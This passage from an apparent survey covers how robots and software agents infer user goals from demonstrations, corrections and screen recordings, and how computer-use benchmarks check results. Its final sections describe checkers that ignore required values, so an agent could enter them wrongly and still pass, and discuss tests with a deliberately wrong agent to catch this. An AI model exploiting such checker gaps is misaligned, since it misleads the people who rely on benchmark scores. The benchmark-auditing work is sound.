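|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
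| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The robot trained for 90 minutes to four hours per task. Answering 75 yes-or-no questions over three hours is little work for a user, and much easier than demonstrating the task again. The robot also learned to use different gaps on the shelf depending on where it started, because the examples showed books in more than one place.

These questions can reveal a bad outcome that the robot reached and scored highly, but only if the user can see the fault. They can't reveal dust hidden under a seated part, for example. They also rarely reveal good outcomes that the classifier wrongly rejects. If the user would be happy with a book lying flat on top of the others but the classifier gives that a low score, the robot is unlikely to ask about it. And because each question is about a single picture, the answer doesn't show whether the robot scraped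 the shelf on the way.

### Pushing the robot while it works

Physical corrections can reveal faults in the movement itself. If a robot carries a mug too high above a table, someone nearby can push its arm down. Most robots that people can safely push treat this as a disturbance and return to the planned path when the person lets go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence about what the person wants.

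As in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum θ·Φ(ξ) of its total features, here such things as height above the table and tilt of the cup. When the person pushes, the robot does three things:

1. It bends its planned path ξ_R smoothly in the direction of the push to estimate the path ξ_H that the person would prefer.
2. It updates the weights according to θ_new = θ + α [ Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) ].
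3. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

The update comes from the maximum entropy model. After an approximation, the log-probability of the preferred path is θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] plus terms that don't depend on θ. A normal prior centered on the starting weights θ₀ subtracts ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2α). Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] for one push, and later pushes add their own differences. Ziebart and colleagues make the same comparison between demonstrated and predicted features, but use a whole demonstration instead of a single push.

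Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. In three tasks, participants had to make the arm hold the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time pushing the learning robot than a robot that returned to its old path, and the learning robot's movements were closer to the desired ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it more predictable.

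The researchers chose the goal of each task, showed participants the desired movement, and told them to produce it with as little pushing as possible. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and only one weight was unknown in each task. The study shows that people can communicate a goal to a robot by pushing it, under conditions that made the pushes about as easy as possible for the robot to interpret.

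#### Corrections that change too much

Pushing a robot arm precisely is hard, so a push often changes something the person meant to leave alone. Suppose a push lowers the path's height feature from 0.8 to 0.5 but also raises its tilt feature from 0 to 0.1. With α = 1, the weight on height falls by 0.3, as intended, but the weight on tilt rises by 0.1. The robot then carries the cup lower but is also more likely to tip it.

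*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem by assuming that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which is height in the example. With a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards themselves by accident, this reduced the number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

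Twelve people then tried both versions on the real arm. When the cup's angle and height were both wrong, updating one weight at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned, but they didn't push with less force or for less time.

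#### When the robot has no word for the problem

A push can change only the weights of features the robot already has. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, simulated a person who wanted a robot to stay away from both a stove and their body. The robot had a feature for the distance to the stove but none for the distance to the person, so it interpreted every push as a correction to its distance from the stove. Learning still helped when the person cared only a little about the missing feature, but when they cared a lot, the robot did worse than one that gave way to each push and learned nothing.

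The method was less affected by a wrong assumption about how people push. It assumes they react to the robot's planned path, but a person who can't see the plan may react to where the arm is. The learning robot's total cost was 15 per cent of the non-learning robot's when the assumption held and 24 per cent when it didn't.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to detect missing features with the safeguard described earlier. They estimate β along with the weights and give a push less influence when the estimated β is low. They acknowledge that this fails when one of the available goals explains the push fairly well. The robot then mistakes a missing feature for slight carelessness by the person, and exposing the error may take many varied corrections.

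Corrections also require someone close enough to notice a problem and push the arm in time. They work much better for faults visible during the movement, such as a tilted cup, than for faults discovered after the arm has moved away, such as a part that hasn't clicked into place. Losey and colleagues add that preferences about timing would need a different method, because theirs infers changes to the arm's path, not its speed.

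### What novices can teach current robots

Recent user studies mostly test whether novices can produce demonstrations that a robot can copy. Demonstrations that complete the task can still be poor training data. In simulations for *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), differences in path, timing or angle of contact among successful demonstrations lowered the trained policy's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. This fits Akgun and Thomaz's observation ten years earlier that demonstrations had consistent outcomes but inconsistent movements.

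The researchers then trained people to demonstrate better, using augmented-reality guidance based on which demonstrations had produced good policies. In a study with 20 novices, policies from trained teachers had success rates 63 percentage points higher than those from untrained teachers on block manipulation and 55 points higher on a longer task. Two months later, with no further training, the trained teachers were still ahead by 24 points on an obstacle task and 39 points on handling unfamiliar fruit.

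*Hand2Robot* (2026) lets people teach with their own hands, converting recordings of a hand into robot movements and redrawing the camera images to match. Three people with no experience of the equipment practised for 15 minutes and gave 20 demonstrations with each of three interfaces. Policies trained on their hand movements succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials, compared with 45.6 per cent for a SpaceMouse desktop controller and 12.2 per cent for a Meta Quest 3 virtual-reality system. With only three people, the exact figures could easily change, but hand demonstrations gave the best policy for each teacher.

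These success rates measure whether a policy completed a task that the researchers had chosen. They don't measure whether the robot inferred what the teacher wanted, and a policy can score well without containing an inferred goal at all. Other recent studies use measures that are even further from the goal:

- *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) collected 168 demonstrations from eight people who guided the arm, used a joystick or made gestures. The researchers judged success by replaying the recordings, which tests the recording and not anything learned from it. They counted the roughly 4 per cent of demonstrations that were unsafe to replay as failures.
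- In *InterPReT* (2026), laypeople taught a race car with demonstrations and spoken or written instructions, and the researchers compared average speeds. By that measure, a policy that only steered left scored 7.688, which was better than the policy one participant had trained. The researchers removed that participant from the analysis.
- In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 non-experts corrected a robot as it worked and then rated the experience. The researchers retrained the robot on an expert's data between rounds, so that everyone would face the same policy. The ratings therefore describe what it was like to give corrections, not what the robot could learn from them.

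To find out whether a robot has recovered a novice's goal, researchers would have to let the novice choose the task and judge the result. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) comes closer to this than the other studies. Over several visits to a realistic home, care providers define their own household tasks and teach them to a robot with one or two arms, with training beforehand and feedback along the way. Because the researchers don't choose the tasks, they can't define success in advance, and the care provider is the obvious person to judge whether the robot has succeeded.

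## Software agents that learn a task from a user's recorded actions

An office worker can teach a software agent by doing a task once while the machine records it, much as a care provider teaches a household robot. Learning on a computer is in some ways easier, because most clicks land on a labelled button, the recording contains the exact text typed, and a program can often read the result from a database. But the recording still doesn't show why the user took those actions.

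### From a recording to written instructions

OpenAI's *Record & Replay* and Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* each describe a commercial feature in which the user records a task while doing it, and the model then drafts a *skill*, a text file that the agent can follow later. OpenAI's agent, Codex, observes the user's actions and the contents of the windows. Anthropic's Claude receives a video of the screen with the clicks, the typing and, if the user leaves the microphone on, speech. A Codex skill lists when to use it, the inputs it needs, the steps, and how to check that the task is done. To repeat the task, the user asks the agent to use the skill and supplies whatever has changed, such as the date range of a report.

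Both companies advise users to explain their goals as well as record their actions. OpenAI suggests stating the goal before starting and adding "hidden preferences that matter" to the skill afterwards. Anthropic suggests talking while working, because the screen doesn't show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options.

Research systems often record more detail. *Work2Skill* (2026) links each click to a screenshot and, where the application provides them, to the labels that screen readers use. These labels can identify the click as one on a button named "Book", not just a position on the screen. The model that writes the skill can return to any part of the recording and is instructed to replace the details of the demonstration with general descriptions. *UI-Mate* (2026) uses a vision-language model to label each step with the user's intent and to split the recording into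 subtasks, each with a completion test. The agent receives a summary of these subtasks without screen coordinates, so it has to find the right button on the live screen.

The written text guides the agent as part of its prompt. In *Work2Skill*, the model chooses each action based on the new request, the written skill, the current screen and its own earlier actions. The text works much like the target ω that some robot policies take as input, except that the user can read and correct the text.

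### One booking, four goals

Suppose a user is shown ten flights and books one that costs £180 and lands at 10:40. It is the cheapest of the ten, one of four under £200, one of five that land before noon and one of two from the same airline. The recording is therefore consistent with several goals: booking the cheapest flight, spending under £200, arriving before noon or flying with that airline.

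If the user was equally likely to pick any flight that met their goal, the probabilities of this booking under the four goals are 1, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/2. With even priors, Bayes' rule gives

- cheapest flight: 0.51
- this airline: 0.26
- under £200: 0.13
- arrive before noon: 0.10

"Cheapest flight" is the most likely goal because it is the only one that predicts this exact flight, but such a guess can easily be wrong. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) describes a user whose task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest one listed, and both people who tried to guess the goal wrote "cheapest". Both goals predicted the same truck, so the guess depended on which goal seemed more common.

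The steps before the booking may be better evidence of the user's goal. Filtering for morning arrivals or sorting the list by price shows a preference that the final booking record doesn't contain.

On the next trip, the choice of goal matters. Suppose these four flights are available:

| Flight | Price | Lands | Airline | Goals it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | £150 | 15:00 | Different | Cheapest, under £200 |
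| Q | £190 | 16:00 | Different | Under £200 |
| R | £230 | 11:00 | Different | Arrive before noon |
| S | £240 | 17:00 | Same | This airline |

If the user books this trip as a second demonstration, choosing Q, R or S leaves only one of the four goals possible. Choosing P leaves two, which the agent can tell apart on a day when the cheapest flight costs £220, because someone who wants the cheapest flight will book it and someone with a £200 limit won't.

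Asking the user is quicker, because two answers are enough to identify any of the four goals. The agent could first ask whether a £150 flight on another airline, landing at 3 pm, would have been acceptable. If so, the goal concerns price, and the agent can ask whether to book the cheapest flight even if it costs £220. If not, the agent can ask whether another airline would be acceptable for a flight that lands before noon.

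The agent's questions can't identify a goal that isn't on its list, and people often want a combination of goals. A user who wants the cheapest flight that lands before noon will answer no and then yes, so the agent will infer that only the arrival time matters and may book a £400 flight.

### Guessing a goal and inferring a reward

Most of these systems prompt a model to guess the goal instead of doing such a calculation. *M²-Miner* (2026) prompts a model for a task that "could be accomplished" through the recorded operations, and all four flight goals meet that description. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) has a model split a tutorial video wherever the user's goal clearly changes and write an instruction for each part. A capable model may weigh the alternatives before it answers, but these systems don't prompt it for probabilities. *Work2Skill* receives the task instruction along with the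 recording, so it infers only the procedure.

Fine-tuning and inverse reinforcement learning are the main alternatives to prompting. Let τ be a recording, g a goal stated in words, and R a reward function.

- *Fine-tuning* trains a model on recordings whose goals are known, by maximising Σ log p(g_i | τ_i).
- *Inverse reinforcement learning* needs no known goals. It looks for the reward that best explains the recordings, for example by maximising Σ log p(τ_i | R).

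Inverse reinforcement learning can apply to a language model if the state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of text or the next use of a tool. Kim and colleagues did this in their experiment with arithmetic tools, where the learned score became more accurate as they added demonstrators. This is evidence that the approach can combine several people's arithmetic skills, but not that it can recover what someone wanted from a recording of their screen.

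### How often models recover the goal

Berkovitch and colleagues measured how well a model can infer a user's goal from recorded actions. They used two datasets made for training software agents, in which people had carried out written instructions, on websites in one and on Android phones in the other. The model is given the screenshots and actions and has to write the instruction.

Two instructions can differ in wording and still describe the same goal, so the researchers compared goals by whether one *satisfies* the other. Goal A satisfies goal B if every reasonable way of completing A also completes B. Two goals match fully if each satisfies the other, and partially if only one does. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but the reverse isn't true, so this pair is a partial match. "Cheapest flight" doesn't satisfy "under $500" even if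 the cheapest flight costs $450 today, because the price could rise.

The table shows how often each description fully matched the original instruction. It covers 50 recordings per dataset for the two people and 100 for the models.

| Who wrote the description | Websites | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

In the phone recordings, the two observers' descriptions matched each other 94 per cent of the time, far more often than they matched the instruction. For example, if the instruction was "turn WiFi on" and the WiFi was already on, the recording showed someone opening a settings page, so observers inferred that the goal was to see the settings. Two observers can agree on the wrong goal, and a better model would probably make the same mistake.

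#### Smaller models and partial credit

Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that private recordings could stay on the device. In their method, a small model first summarises each action, using the screens just before and after it for context. It puts any speculation about the user's intent in a separate field, which the system discards. A second, fine-tuned model then infers the user's goal from the summaries.

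At first the second model invented details. Its training examples paired incomplete summaries with complete instructions, so it had learned to add details that weren't in the summaries. Removing such details from the training instructions raised precision from 0.756 to 0.814 but lowered recall from 0.773 to 0.746.

Precision and recall here are based on the separate facts in each goal, as they were for the cooking videos. On websites, the two-stage method with Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B had an F1 score of 0.752, compared with 0.659 when the researchers prompted the same model to reason step by step. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 with a prompt. On phones, the small and large models were about equal, at 0.630 and 0.634. *Small models, big results* (Cohen and Halpern, 2026), a summary published by Google, describes the results as better than those of "significantly larger models", but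 the small model did better only on websites, and by a small margin.

A predicted goal can get a high F1 score and still contain a serious error. Suppose the true goal is the cheapest flight from London to Rome on Friday, and the model writes "a flight from London to Rome on Friday that lands before noon". If the scorer splits each goal into five facts (a flight, the origin, the destination, the day and the selection rule), four of them match and F1 is 0.8. This is higher than the method's average, but an agent that follows the model's description could book the wrong flight. Under Berkovitch and colleagues' rule, the two descriptions don't match even partially.

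#### Goals that users had themselves

In both of those studies, somebody had assigned the goals. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead used two months of logs from 90 people's own phones. When the software detected a switch between apps, participants wrote down what they were trying to do. A model then had to group the stream of actions by goal and describe each goal.

Each description was scored on how similar its meaning was to that of the participant's own description, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Four small open models scored between 0.11 and 0.24 before fine-tuning and between 0.47 and 0.50 afterwards. The best closed model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.32 without fine-tuning. Two of the fine-tuned models also found every boundary between goals, which may have been easy because the participants' statements were tied to app switches.

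These are large gains, but a similarity of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the goals were right, and it isn't comparable with the match rates above. Two different goals for the same flight could also score as quite similar. The closed models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

*GUIDE* (2026) identifies users' goals by recording the users as they think aloud. The benchmark's correct answers are based mostly on this narration, but the models it tests see only the video.

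### Using a recording on a new task

*Work2Skill* tested whether skills remain useful when the task changes. It altered the details of 64 everyday computer tasks, such as the destination, date and seat preference of a flight booking. Having a skill learned from the original task raised the share of altered tasks that GPT-5.5 fully completed from 37.5 to 46.9 per cent, and the share for Opus 4.8 from 45.3 to 54.7 per cent. The instructions stated the new requirements, so the gains come from knowing the procedure better and don't show that a recording can reveal an unstated preference.

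*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 edited Google Slides presentations with and without a demonstration. On 43 vague requests, such as "make this slide look more professional", it succeeded on 33 without a demonstration, 37 with a plain list of the demonstrated actions, and 39 when the list was grouped under named subgoals. On 42 precisely worded tasks, demonstrations made no clear difference.

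This suggests that demonstrations help most when the instruction is ambiguous, although grouping beat a plain list by only two tasks. But an agent could pass without matching the user's taste. For "make title and subtitle consistent", the checker accepted any font size and weight as long as both lines matched.

### How a program checks the result

Computer-use benchmarks commonly decide success by inspecting the final state. Maheshwari, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Screen2Bench*, write each check as

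f(s) = 1 if q(s) = v, and 0 otherwise,

where q is a query about the final state s and v is the expected answer. A flight task might have one query for the destination, which must return "Rome", and another for the number of bookings, which must return 1.

The goal region consists of every final state that passes all the checks. The tolerance depends on which details the checks ignore, rather than on a distance ε. If no query covers the price, a £900 booking passes. A query usually requires an exact match, so "£180" might fail against "180.00" unless the checker converts both to the same format.

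According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the desktop benchmark OSWorld checks the final state of the applications and the virtual machine. The website benchmark WebArena compares the agent's answer, the page address and the page contents with expected values.

Checking some goals also requires a record of what happened earlier. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a simple checker for clinic bookings, which tests whether exactly one booking and one patient record came after the change the agent had to deal with, whether the booked clinic was the right one at that moment, and whether the agent's report matches the database. It could not confirm that the agent had booked the nearest slot, because the logs didn't include that information. A checker for "cheapest flight" has the same problem, because the booking record contains the £180 price but not the prices of the other nine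 flights.

### Errors in the checkers

A checker produces false acceptances when it omits a task requirement. Maheshwari and colleagues found this problem when they asked Claude Code, a general coding agent, to build benchmarks from screen recordings of healthcare software. Some of its checkers ignored required values, so an agent could enter those values incorrectly and still pass.

To address this, they test the checker before using it. A separate agent deliberately completes the task incorrectly, and the checker should reject the result. They also measure how many wrong values a checker catches. If a flight form has five required fields and the checker reads only three, changing each field in turn will reveal two errors that the checker misses. Their system, which includes these tests, beat Claude Code alone on 71 of 72 comparisons when both used Claude Opus 5.5, though some of these comparisons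 measured how closely the copied software resembled the original. They acknowledge that the tests can't guarantee that a checker will catch every mistake.

False rejections occur when the checker expects one solution and the agent finds another. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* re-examined attempts that benchmarks had scored as failures:

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Acceptable work rejected | Broken tasks |
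|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |

In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations and still failed. On a fourth benchmark, AssistantBench, broken tasks caused 21.7 per cent of the examined failures. The problems included search engines that no longer worked and pages that required visitors to prove they were human.

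Errors of this size can noticeably change a reported score. Suppose an agent passes 70 per cent of OSWorld's tasks. If 14 per cent of its failures are really successes, its true success rate is 70 + 0.14 × 30 = 74.2 per cent, assuming every pass is genuine. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show whether that assumption holds.

The two AI judges, Codex and Claude, also found fewer wrongly rejected attempts when they reviewed them without screenshots. Codex's count fell from 14 to 8, and Claude's fell from 10 to 6.

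Less is known about how often checkers accept failed attempts. *EnvOS* tested its checkers on deliberately corrupted records, but 16 of the 19 corruptions came from a single archive, so it reports individual cases instead of error rates. Measuring the rate would require auditing attempts that passed, including the parts of the final state that the checker never reads.
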